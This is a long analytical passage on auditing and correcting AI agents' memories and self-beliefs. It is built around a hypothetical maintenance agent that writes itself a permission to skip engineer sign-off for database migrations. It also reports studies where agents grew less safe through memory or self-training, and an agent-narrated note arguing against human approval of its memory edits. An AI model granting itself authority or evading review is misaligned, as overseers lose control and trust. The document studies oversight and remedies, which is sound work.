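Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, offer a more precise test for records that pair an action with a score. Suppose the furniture company's agent has logged two ways of backing up the database, with a score of 0.9 for a full copy and 0.1 for a partial one. If it then chooses the full copy, it may be using the scores, or it may prefer the name, or it may simply pick the first entry. ReplayLens distinguishes these explanations by changing the history and presenting the same choice again:

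- Outcome reassignment swaps the scores, so that the partial copy now has 0.9.
- Pair transport moves each action with its score to another position in the log.
- Consistent renaming gives the actions new names in both the log and the list of choices.
- Key-slot reassignment moves the names and leaves the scores in place, which changes both the pairing and the order.

Xu and colleagues show why ordinary observation isn't enough. They trained five pairs of small programs to choose the action with the best total score. The two programs in each pair made the same choices on the original histories. When the researchers reordered the entries in those histories, one program changed none of its choices and the other changed between 54% and 80% of them.

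The method also corrects for chance variation. The researchers run each version of the history twice, measure how often choices differ between versions, and subtract how often they differ within a version. For a yes/no choice, the expected result is (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a yes under the two versions. If the maintenance agent asks 80% of the time with either version of its memory, two runs will disagree 32% of the time by chance, and the expected result after the correction is 0. If it asks 80% of the time with one version and 30% with the other, the expected result is 0.25.

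GPT-6 Astra used the scores in a test where it chose among four ways of collecting data after seeing 24 past results. Swapping the scores produced a corrected difference of 0.81 in its choices, while moving intact pairs or renaming the actions consistently produced none. It always chose the action with the highest average score, on both the original and the swapped histories.

In a longer task, the agent received eight past results, ran three new experiments and then submitted a design for a machine-learning model. Its designs scored an average of 0.618 with the true history and 0.359 when the scores in that history were swapped, although the results of its new experiments were genuine. The agent relied on the false history enough to do worse than a program that tried three designs at random and submitted the best one it had seen, which scored 0.443 with the same history.

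In a debugging experiment, new evidence corrected more of the error. Swapping the results changed the agent's first choice of repair in 60% of cases but its final choice in only 17%, and lowered its average score on hidden tests from 1.000 to 0.875. A wrong repair fails its test immediately, which gave the agent a chance to notice the mistake.

These tests used short entries with a name, a numerical score and a position. A prose belief has no score to swap, but an engineer could still test one feature at a time, for example by keeping the nine outcomes in the agent's belief and changing only who carried out the migrations.

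### Verdicts on individual memories in MemoSync

In daily work, few people will rerun every task with an altered memory. MemoSync, the memory system that Zhang and colleagues built for coding agents, offers an easier check, which reads the agent's finished work. One developer they interviewed had asked an agent why it broke a rule, and the agent apologized but later made the same mistake again.

Before a task, MemoSync shows the developer the memories selected for the agent's context, and the developer confirms the selection. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation compares the full exchange with each memory and gives one of four verdicts: the agent violated the memory, the memory shaped the agent's actions, the memory did not apply, or it had no visible effect. MemoSync also marks whether the verdict comes from this audit or from the agent's own citations. In the paper's example,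 a project rule requires prices in whole cents. The agent enters 12.5 for a $12.50 order without mentioning the rule, and the audit reports a violation. The developer can open the exact line and require the rule in context for the next task.

Nobody changes a memory to see what happens, so the four verdicts differ in how much they establish. For the sentence "I ask the engineer on duty before every migration", they could mean the following:

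| Verdict | What the reviewer saw | What might still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | The agent ran a migration without asking | The sentence might have influenced other choices |
| Shaped | The agent asked and cited the sentence | It might have asked without it |
| No visible effect | The agent asked but didn't mention the sentence | It might not have asked without it |
| Not applicable | The agent ran no migration | It might have avoided a migration because of the sentence |

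"Violated" is the most dependable of the four, because the reviewer only has to compare a rule with an action. For the other three, the reviewer has to guess what the agent would have done with a different memory. The reviewer is also a copy of the same agent, so it may share the agent's misreading.

In a trial with 132 participants, people using MemoSync completed programming tasks better than people using automatic memory or a plain text file. They also had the highest average agreement between what they expected the agent to remember and what it did remember. The trial compared complete systems, including their other controls, so it didn't measure how often the verdicts were right. An overseer could use the verdicts to choose which memories to test properly, starting with a self-belief that the agent cites whenever it decides not to ask.

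### What never reaches the text

An agent can also act on tendencies and experience that its reflection store doesn't describe. Results from Liu and colleagues give an idea of how much the model's weights contribute. In the sales cases, the 11 models gave unsafe responses almost half of the time with no memory. In customer service, after the models read the same kind of memories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses, while nine of the ten others gave them at least 90% of the time and the tenth also gave unsafe responses. The text alone therefore could not have determined the behaviour.

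An agent can learn something nobody has written down from episodes that the software retrieves directly. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it acted as if refunds earned good ratings. This could happen with only the episode in the store, so an overseer who searched the store for a sentence such as "I should offer refunds freely" could have found nothing.

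Some agents train on their own experience, which changes their weights, so restoring an earlier memory file would not undo the changes. Shao and colleagues examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns from solving them. Over 200 training steps, the models gradually responded less safely to a standard set of harmful requests, even though the researchers found no explicitly harmful content in the training data. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

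The surrounding software can change too. In another of their experiments, a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's work on coding problems and settled on making three attempts and selecting the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although no belief about the agent had changed. This apparently happened because the selection step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

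Even what an agent writes down may be outside the files an overseer checks. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents stored what they learned on Moltbook in SOUL.md, but also in new notes, logs, skill files and changes to Python code. If the maintenance agent writes a script that runs migrations without a confirmation step, the script can keep doing so after the engineer has deleted every sentence saying the agent doesn't need to ask.

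### An experiment on self-beliefs

None of these experiments changes a single sentence about the agent's own ability or authority and measures whether the agent then acts more independently. The furniture company could run one on a copy of its database. The harness would let the agent ask an engineer before a migration but wouldn't require it to. The engineer would place one of these sentences in the agent's store:

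| Sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "I have run nine migrations. Seven succeeded without help, an engineer corrected the plan for one, and one destroyed customer data." | The accurate belief, for comparison |
| "I have run nine migrations. All nine succeeded without help." | Whether a claim about ability changes conduct |
| "I need not ask before running migrations." | Whether a stated permission changes it |
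| "Migrations no longer need sign-off." | Whether the first person matters |
| "The previous agent ran nine migrations. All nine succeeded without help." | Whether it matters whose ability the sentence describes |
| A sentence about the office's opening hours | Whether unrelated text has the same effect |

She would record whether the agent asks, only informs someone, or goes ahead alone, and would score the migration's success separately. She would also save each run's complete prompt to confirm that the sentence reached the model. She would need about 80 runs with each sentence, or roughly 480 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in how often the agent asks from 80% to 60% of the time.

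She could then repeat the test with the nine episodic records in the agent's context. The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the records would often influence the agent more than the sentence does, so a false claim of nine successes might do less harm when the agent can also see the record of the failure. Moving the sentence from the reflection store to SOUL.md would show whether its position matters, and running the test on several models would show how much the result depends on training.

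She could use the results to decide where to intervene. If only the permission makes the agent ask less often, she should search the store for permissions and worry less about boasts. If the sentence about opening hours has the same effect as the others, she should give the agent less text. If the agent goes ahead alone whichever sentence it reads, she should make the harness block migrations until an engineer approves them.

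## What happens when an overseer corrects a belief

Suppose the engineer's experiment shows that the maintenance agent asks less often when its store contains a permission not to. She decides to correct the belief. By then the sentence about migrations is two weeks old, and the agent has gone on writing:

| Date | Where | Text | What the agent based it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Reflection store | "I am reliable at database migrations and need not ask before running them." | The nine migration records |
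| 4 June | Operating instructions | "Migrations no longer need sign-off." | The sentence of 1 June |
| 8 June | Reflection store | "I can run migrations at weekends, when no engineer is on duty." | The sentence of 1 June and a log of weekend traffic |
| 10 June | Reflection store | "The orders table takes forty minutes to copy." | A backup that the agent timed |

On 15 June the engineer finds the sentence of 1 June. She hasn't yet seen the others.

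### Rewriting, deleting, contradicting and rolling back

She could replace the sentence with the accurate account of the nine migrations and add, "I ask before each migration." If the software also recomputes the sentence's embedding, a search that used to find the permission will probably find this version instead. The new words are hers, so the store should list her as their author. Otherwise a colleague might take "I ask before each migration" for the agent's own conclusion.

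Deleting the sentence is quicker, but it leaves nothing in the reflection store about whether to ask for sign-off. The agent then has to rely on whatever else it reads, including operating instructions that still contain the line "Migrations no longer need sign-off."

She could also leave the sentence alone and add a counter-statement, such as "On 15 June an engineer decided that you must ask before every migration." This preserves the decision and its date, and the agent may read both the next time it reflects. But a search could return the old permission without the new rule. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that avoids this problem by keeping every version of a belief, marking one as active, and leaving the others out of normal searches.

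Finally, she could roll back the whole store. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that saves a complete snapshot every time the agent writes something. A user can restore a snapshot by its number or by describing it in ordinary language, after which the agent searches only that version. Restoring the snapshot of 31 May would remove both the permission and the weekend plan, even if the engineer never noticed that they were connected. It would also remove the useful note about the orders table. It wouldn't change the operating instructions if they are in a file outside the memory system, and it couldn't reverse a migration that the agent had already run. The paper explicitly leaves such effects to the application.

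All four corrections leave the nine migration records in place. A rollback to 31 May even restores the same store from which the agent drew its conclusion on 1 June.

### How a deleted belief comes back

The simplest way for the belief to return is for the agent to write it again. Suppose the agent reviews its records weekly and each review has a 10% chance of producing the permission. The figure is invented, but at that rate the chance that the permission is back within half a year is

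1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.94

The model's training may raise the rate, since models often overestimate their own success. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "backflow" to mean a loop in which deleted content returns to memory from the model's weights, or to the weights from memory. The paper's method keeps a list of deleted memories' identifiers and filters those memories out of every search. A newly written sentence would have a new identifier, so this list alone wouldn't stop the maintenance agent from writing the permission again. To prevent rewriting, the method also retrains the model to be uncertain about the deleted material, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't do.

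A deleted sentence can also survive in text that the agent derived from it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in users' messages, deleted the codes from the stored messages, and tried to make the agent reveal them. When the software had stored only key facts from each conversation, an agent running on Gemma 3 12B revealed the code in 21% of cases both before and after the deletion, because it was reading the code from the summary. The rate fell to zero when the researchers rewrote, removed or redacted the summaries too. They ran the deletion test on 50 conversations and counted only exact copies of the code. A belief about migrations can survive in paraphrase, which is harder to detect.

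The problem is much larger in systems that derive many other items from memories. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on collections of tool-use records and long tasks. After a source was deleted or corrected, or a tool it depended on was changed, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, including summaries, saved outputs and reusable procedures. None of the six systems was designed to withdraw everything that depended on a source.

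Deleting a belief can leave copies on disk. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that one version of mem0, a widely used memory system, writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table. Deleted text can also remain in unused database pages and in backups. This is a serious problem if a user wants private information erased. But an old copy affects the agent's behaviour only if something puts it back into the prompt, for instance when someone restores a backup. The engineer has good reason to keep a copy that the agent can't access, because she may later need to show what the agent believed when it ran a particular migration.

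A search by wording will miss some related text. *MemCut* (2026) examines whether an agent can still work out a deleted fact from other memories after a cleanup. Facts that the agent could reconstruct through a chain of relations were the most recoverable in 12 of 16 configurations. The evidence for them named the right people and firms but didn't use the words of the deletion request, which may be why the cleanup missed it. The same could happen in the maintenance agent's store, where a search for "ask" or "sign-off" would not find "A migration with a fresh backup cannot lose data", although that sentence could lead the agent to the same behaviour.

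### Tallam's five layers

A correction may therefore fix the text that is easiest to read and leave the behaviour as it was. Tallam's *Layered Mutability* offers a general account of why. It scores each of an agent's five changeable layers from 0 to 1 on four properties: how visible the layer is (*o*), how reversible it is (*r*), how often it changes (μ), and how strongly it affects later behaviour (*c*). It then combines them into a "governance load", which is meant to indicate how hard the layer is to oversee:

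*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

| Layer | Visible (*o*) | Reversible (*r*) | Changes (μ) | Affects behaviour (*c*) | Governance load (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Later training that shapes conduct | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
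| Further changes to weights | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these scores to illustrate the argument and did not measure them on any agent. The ranking depends on the scores chosen. If the visibility of memory were 0.35 instead of 0.55, its load would rise to 0.91, just above the load for weights. The load for weights would be zero in an agent that never trains on its own experience. The table still conveys that the self-narrative changes most often but is the easiest layer to oversee, because people can read it and restore it.

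To describe what a rollback leaves behind, Tallam first defines the total drift between two times as a weighted sum of the changes in each layer:

*D*(*t*₀, *t*₁) = Σ α_ℓ *d*_ℓ

Here *d*_ℓ is the distance that layer ℓ has moved, and α_ℓ is the importance of that layer for safety. Let *x*(*t*₀) and *x*(*t*₁) be the agent's complete state at the two times, and let *R*ₖ be a rollback that restores the layers down to depth *k* and leaves deeper ones alone. The residual drift is

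Δₖ = *D*(*x*(*t*₀), *R*ₖ(*x*(*t*₁)))

This is the distance between the original agent and the agent after the rollback. Dividing it by the total drift gives the share of the change that the rollback did not undo.

On this definition, restoring a self-description file can't bring the residual drift to zero if the memory has changed, because the sum includes the change in memory even if it doesn't affect what the agent does. The formula therefore can't be used to tell whether the behaviour returns to normal.

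A model's weights are a clearer example of something that correcting text doesn't change. Zhao, Dai and colleagues worked with a model component trained on tool-use records, some of which later went out of date. Repairing the written store raised the component's score for suppressing the outdated material only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Repairing the store and retraining the component raised it to 86.4%.

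### An experiment with a restored self-description

Tallam tested the behavioural question on an agent running gpt-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful, thorough answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited version called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. In two of the four conditions, the agent also accumulated memories under the edited description. Users who wanted quick answers messaged it repeatedly, and the agent decided whether to store their messages. In one message, a user wrote that the team cared more about getting a first answer fast than about getting a complete one.

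The agent then gave advice on five tasks in which haste could do harm: an urgent security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a contract with a vague clause, and a barely tested software fix. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five scales. The "trait" score measured how much the answer reflected the concise, decisive style of the edited description.

| Condition | Trait | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
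|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Editing the description raised the trait score from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring it while keeping the memory lowered the score only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was therefore

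(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

On the other scales, the same calculation gives about 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so restoring the description had almost no effect on the last two.

The experiment is small, with one author, one family of models and five tasks, and Tallam calls it preliminary. The judge was a model that saw the agent's current self-description along with each answer, so the description may have influenced its scores. This matters less for the most important comparison, between the first and last rows, because the judge saw the same description in both. A gap of 3.4 points on a seven-point scale is also too large to come from occasional one-point scoring errors. The exact ratio is much less certain. The edited description alone had already produced the maximum trait score, so the experiment can't show how much further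 the memory might have raised it.

### Obeying users or keeping an altered self-model

Tallam interprets the result as drift in the agent's identity that survived in its memory. But the messages the agent received were requests from users, and it may have remembered that a team wanted quick answers and given them without changing its view of itself. The agent did disregard its restored instructions, which warned against gaining speed by missing important uncertainty, but it might have done so only because it gave more weight to what users wanted.

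The stored entries could help to settle this. "The team prefers brief answers" is a belief about users, while "I am decisive" is a self-belief. The paper prints the messages that the agent received but not the entries it wrote. Four further conditions would distinguish the two explanations more directly:

| Added condition | Expected trait score if the agent is obeying users | Expected trait score if the edited description altered its self-model |
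|---|---|---|
| Original description throughout, with the same user messages and the resulting memory | About 5.4 | Close to 2.0 |
| Edited description during ordinary tasks with no requests for speed, then the original restored and the memory kept | Close to 2.0 | Well above 2.0 |
| Original description restored, with only the entries about users' wishes removed | Close to 2.0 | Well above 2.0 |
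| Original description restored and all memory kept, but the tasks come from a team that asks for full explanations | Close to 2.0 | Well above 2.0 |

The condition in the top row is the most important, because the agent in the original experiment never built up memories under its original description. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the description under which the agent received them. The result might fall between the two predictions, which would suggest that both had an effect. Another condition, with irrelevant memories of the same length, would show whether any additional text makes the agent less careful.

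The two explanations call for different corrections. If the agent is obeying users, the operator has to decide which user preferences may override its instructions, and deleting self-beliefs wouldn't help. If the agent has changed its view of itself, the overseer needs to find the entries that express the new view. In either case, the overseer can't assume that restoring the description is enough. Restoring the memory too would have worked in this experiment, since it would have recreated the first condition exactly, but an agent with months of useful memories would lose them.

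### Following a belief to what depends on it

Several groups have looked for ways to correct more than one sentence without discarding the whole store. Most of them work from a dependency graph, a record of which stored items the software used to produce which others. In *MEMOREPAIR*, the software follows these links from the faulty item to everything derived from it, directly or through other items. It withdraws all of these items from use before it repairs any. It then builds replacements from the material that remains, tests each one, and puts it back into use only if it and the repaired items it relies on have passed.

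When the records of the links were complete, no faulty item remained available, but this follows from the design. The results on how much was lost and on missing links are more informative. On the tool-use data, between 22% and 45% of the items that the software considered for repair became available again. After deletions in the data on long tasks, only 5% did. An agent may therefore permanently lose much of what it derived from a bad source.

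When the researchers removed only 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because losing one link can hide a whole branch of later items. That is about what one would expect if each item were at the end of a chain of 19 links, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.17. The maintenance agent's chain is much shorter, but if the agent edits its files directly, it may record no links at all. *MemTX* (2026) describes a similar method and acknowledges the same limit, that it can't repair a derivation nobody recorded.

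It is also hard to decide what to do with an item that has other support. When *Stashbird* (2026) deletes an episode, it keeps any fact or relation that at least one other episode supports. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) and *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describe rebuilding a summary of several records from the records that remain. These rules preserve a lot of useful memory, but they can be too lenient for self-beliefs.

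*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this weakness explicit. Its method keeps a step in the agent's reasoning if at least one of the step's sources is unaffected by the fault, without checking that this source supports the whole step. A plan that sets both a destination and a budget is kept even if its one sound source supports only the destination. If the furniture company used the same rule for reflections, it would keep the weekend plan of 8 June because of the traffic log. The log shows that few customers shop at weekends, but not that the agent may work without an engineer.

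Wang, Yu and colleagues tested their method on 150 constructed cases of shopping, travel booking and customer support, using GPT-4o. Each case began with a faulty memory that someone had already identified. The method produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what needed repair. The cases barely tested the method's way of quarantining derived memories, because all 143 candidates stayed in use, 141 of them after passing the lenient test of support.

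They then loaded each repaired store into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. The failure came back in 26.6% of the cases that the method had apparently fixed. Most of these failures involved stale memories, which had survived an earlier failed update or deletion, and for those cases the rate was 78.1%. When the researchers reran nearly every step that could be rerun, instead of only those needed for the answer, the overall rate fell to 7.1%, but the average number of calls to the model rose from 5.7 to 24. The faults were artificial and each result comes from a single run. Still, one right answer after a correction isn't enough for an overseer to conclude that the correction worked.

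These studies also differ from the engineer's problem because they mostly begin with a bad source and remove what the agent derived from it. In the engineer's case, the nine migration records are accurate, and the agent made the error when it generalised from them. If the software deleted the sentence and rebuilt it from the same records with the same prompt, it could easily produce the same permission.

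### A procedure for correcting a belief

The engineer could correct the migration sentence in seven steps.

1. Save a copy of the store, the agent's other files and its scripts, and pause the reflection loop. The copy preserves the evidence, and the pause stops the agent from building on the belief while she works.

2. Find everything that depends on the sentence. She follows its provenance forward to the weekend plan and the line in the operating instructions. She then looks for material with no recorded link, including scheduled jobs and scripts that skip a confirmation step. It helps to search for anything that would make the agent ask less often, whatever words it uses.

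3. Quarantine these items together, so that she can still read them but the agent can't retrieve them. If she corrected them one by one, the agent could use the weekend plan to justify restoring the permission. Zhao, Dai and colleagues found that skipping this step cut the repair time by about half but left every affected item in use while the repair was going on. She should also suspend the agent's access to the live database until she has finished.

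4. Revise each item according to what its evidence supports. The sentence of 1 June becomes an accurate account of the nine migrations. The weekend plan becomes "Few customers use the site at weekends." The operating instructions go back to requiring approval. The note about the orders table never depended on the permission, so it stays as it is.

5. Decide what to do about the source episodes. The migration records are true, and deleting them would also remove the failure that the agent most needs to remember. She keeps them and adds what they lack, such as a note that one success depended on an engineer's correction. An invented episode, such as the meeting in Claudius's notes, belongs in quarantine. She also adds a dated record of her own decision that the agent must ask, and has the software include it whenever the agent reflects on migrations. The agent may learn from this record in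 ways she doesn't intend, which a later section discusses.

6. Check what the agent did while it held the belief. Correcting the store doesn't reverse a migration, so she looks for any that it ran without approval between 1 and 15 June and inspects the tables they changed.

7. Retest the behaviour in a fresh session on a copy of the database, then restart the reflection loop and test again after several reviews. The first test can detect dependent items that she missed, and the later one can detect a belief that has grown back.

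She can use Tallam's ratio to judge the result. Suppose the agent asked for approval in 18 of 20 test runs before it wrote the permission, in 6 of 20 while the permission was in the store, and in 13 of 20 after the correction. The share of the change that remains is

(18 − 13) / (18 − 6) ≈ 0.42

With so few runs, a drop from 18 to 13 is near the limit of what she could distinguish from chance, so she should run more before drawing a conclusion. If the gap persists, she has probably missed something that still discourages the agent from asking. She can then restore the snapshot of 31 May on the test copy. If the agent again asks as often as it used to, the cause is in text it has written since then. If it doesn't, she should look outside the store, at the agent's other files, its scripts, and any change in the model.

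## Approving beliefs before they take effect, and the cost of reviewing them

The engineer found the migration sentence two weeks after the agent wrote it, by which time other entries depended on it. With an approval gate, she could have read the sentence on 1 June, before the agent used it.

### How an approval gate works

When the agent asks to store "I am reliable at database migrations and need not ask before running them", the gate in *memorywire* saves the sentence with a marker that hides it from every search. The reviewer receives the request, the difference between the current memory and the proposed one, and sometimes a reason for the change. If she approves the sentence, the agent can retrieve it from then on; if she rejects it, it stays hidden. Either way, the software records who decided and when.

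The gate can hold deletions and merges for approval, as well as new entries. If it held only new entries, the agent could widen its authority by deleting "I ask the engineer on duty before every migration". The gate doesn't cover expiry, which removes or demotes old entries by rule, such as those that haven't been recalled for some number of days. The record of the failed migration could disappear that way without anyone's approval.

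The gate also applies only if the agent asks for approval or its request matches a rule the operator has set. If the operator sets no rules, the agent decides which of its beliefs need approval.

The reviewing interface has an optional feature that automatically approves and logs a kind of change once the reviewer has made a set number of consistent decisions about it. This would save time on routine facts, but it is poorly suited to self-beliefs. The maintenance agent went from asking every time to almost never asking through four small edits, each of which looked acceptable. If a reviewer approved the first few, the feature could let the next one through unread.

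Some coding tools also hold new memories for the user to review. In Google's *Auto Memory*, a feature of the command-line agent Gemini CLI, a background agent reads past sessions and drafts possible memories. It can't edit the active memory files. Its drafts wait in an inbox, and the software applies them only when the user approves. By default, it drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs leave the inbox empty. Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025) shows each new memory as pending in the chat window, where the user can approve, edit or discard it.

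### Holding changes or logging them

A company could instead let every change take effect immediately, log it, and reverse bad changes later. Suppose the maintenance agent runs one migration a week and an engineer reads the log once a week. A false permission would then be active for three and a half days on average, and about half of such permissions would affect a migration before the engineer removed them.

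An approval gate avoids this but delays useful lessons for just as long. For example, "Take a backup before altering a table" would wait in the review queue while the agent kept altering tables without backups.

Reading 100 log entries takes as long as reading 100 proposals, so neither method saves the engineer any work. But log entries she doesn't get to stay in force, while unread proposals stay out of the agent's memory. If nobody reads anything, the company using the log has an unsupervised agent, and the company using proposals has one that has stopped learning. In practice, a busy reviewer is likely to clear the queue by approving everything unread. The company then has the risks of the log and a false record that a person checked each belief.

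### Anthropic's dreaming

Anthropic offers a version of the reflection loop with a natural point for review. The company announced it in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) under the name dreaming, as a research preview, an early release that developers had to request. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation page, describes the process:

1. A developer supplies one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, chooses a model, and can add general instructions.
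2. The software copies the store. Claude then merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights from the transcripts. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.
3. The result is a separate store, and the original remains unchanged.
4. The developer reviews the new store and either attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

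Developers may also skip the review and let dreaming update the memory automatically.

Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value makes sense for a changed address or a new coding convention, but for self-beliefs it could favour those that have drifted. If the store contains "I ask before every migration" from January and "I need not ask" from June, the June entry would survive, although nobody gave the agent permission to stop asking.

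The instructions guide the whole process, so they can tell Claude to focus on coding style or to preserve certain content, but a command such as "change sentence X to Y" generally has no effect. An engineer who wants to correct one belief has to edit the new store herself before attaching it. She also can't rely on simply comparing the two stores, because a reorganisation may move and merge so much text that one new permission is hard to spot among hundreds of harmless changes.

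The engineer can read the transcript of the dreaming run, which shows what Claude read and wrote, to find out where a new belief came from. Developers can follow the transcript live, and the software archives it when the run ends. If a run fails or someone cancels it, the unfinished store is still available to inspect, so the engineer should take care not to attach it by mistake.

The review covers only what dreaming produces. Agents on the same platform also write to their memory stores during ordinary work, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* lists read-and-write access as the default. The maintenance agent could store its migration sentence during a session, and later sessions could read it before any dreaming run.

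Developers can restrict this by attaching a store as read-only, which the file system enforces. A session can have up to eight stores, so the furniture company could keep the agent's role and authority in a read-only store and its working notes in a writable one. This protects the official text from changes, but the agent could still write "Migrations no longer need sign-off" in its notes and read that alongside the official text.

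Each change to a memory creates a version that nobody can alter afterwards, except to redact its content. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, a version can record its author as an agent's session, a human user, an API key (a credential that a program uses) or a service account. Such a record would have answered part of the question in the MJ Rathbun case, although an entry from a session doesn't identify the person who started the session.

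The platform keeps each version of a memory for at least 30 days, and keeps recent versions of current memories for longer. An engineer who wants to compare May's text with January's should therefore export the history. The platform has no single command for a rollback, so she has to retrieve the old text and write it back.

None of these product features is evidence that reviewers catch agents' false beliefs about themselves. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory. That figure measures how well agents did their tasks, and it would be the same if nobody had ever read the stored memories.

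### The dispute over human approval

The main argument for an approval gate is that it keeps authority with people. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a literature review and self-described research draft, recommends separating what an agent may learn from what it may do. An agent may propose wider permissions for itself but should not grant them. A gate on memory applies the same principle. DeChant's rule is that agents should not edit their memories, and the gate relaxes this by letting an agent draft memories for a person to approve.

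The opposing case appears in a short note by tkellogg (2026), in *On Trusting Agents With Their Own Memories*. The note's narrator identifies itself as an AI agent that controls its own memory and works with a person called Tim. It gives three reasons against human approval of every change:

- People can't review memories at scale, so an agent that has to wait for them can't adapt as it works.
- An agent that can't update its memory will have an increasingly outdated picture of itself.
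- Somebody or something has to be trusted, and a human reviewer or a second agent can fail too.

Tim's alternative is to log every memory change in the version-control system git, keep a journal of every conversation, and audit both. The note lists the dangers, including that an agent could selectively forget criticism or reinforce flattering beliefs about itself. It reports that the arrangement is working "so far" but doesn't give the number of changes Tim has read or errors he has found. The agent also admits that it can't verify its own account of why it edits its memory.

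The first reason is a strong argument against requiring approval for every belief, but it applies to Tim's audits too, since he has the same number of hours to read. The second reason is right about some beliefs. "I have run nine migrations" becomes false after the tenth, but software could update that number from the database's log without the agent's or the engineer's judgement. A belief about whether the agent must ask for approval doesn't go out of date in this way, because it changes only when someone at the company decides to change it.

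*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a different objection, that the work of approving gradually makes people worse at it. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. An engineer who approves beliefs about migrations but no longer plans any may lose the knowledge she needs to see that a fresh backup doesn't make a migration safe.

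One position paper, based on other people's research, recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills, and adding pauses that make them think. It doesn't test these remedies, but it does suggest that the company should keep its reviewers doing some of the work they review.

### How well people review when there is a lot to approve

The available measurements concern commands and code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professionals had to approve commands as they worked with the company's coding agent. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the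 same commands, regardless of session length.

The participants worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most human approvals in its own product. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which makes the 89% hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the decline over a session is a warning for anyone who plans to have one person review hundreds of memory entries.

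In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A plan may give people enough context to form an opinion, or they may have more reasons to reject a plan, including preference. If the first explanation is right, an engineer might judge ten related memory changes better as one proposal than as ten separate prompts.

Reviewers also approve more readily when they can't tell what a change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on the files. A memory diff that shows only the text of a belief has the same defect. An engineer who reads "I take full ownership of the database" learns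 little unless she also sees what the agent would do differently after reading it.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied review over a much longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

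| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra changes received only a quick approval.

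The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. The reviews it lost may have been catching few problems, or the harm may be of a kind that reversals don't reveal, such as code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Errors in self-beliefs could be harder to notice, because faulty code often breaks something visible, while an agent's false belief that it has a permission may do no harm for months.

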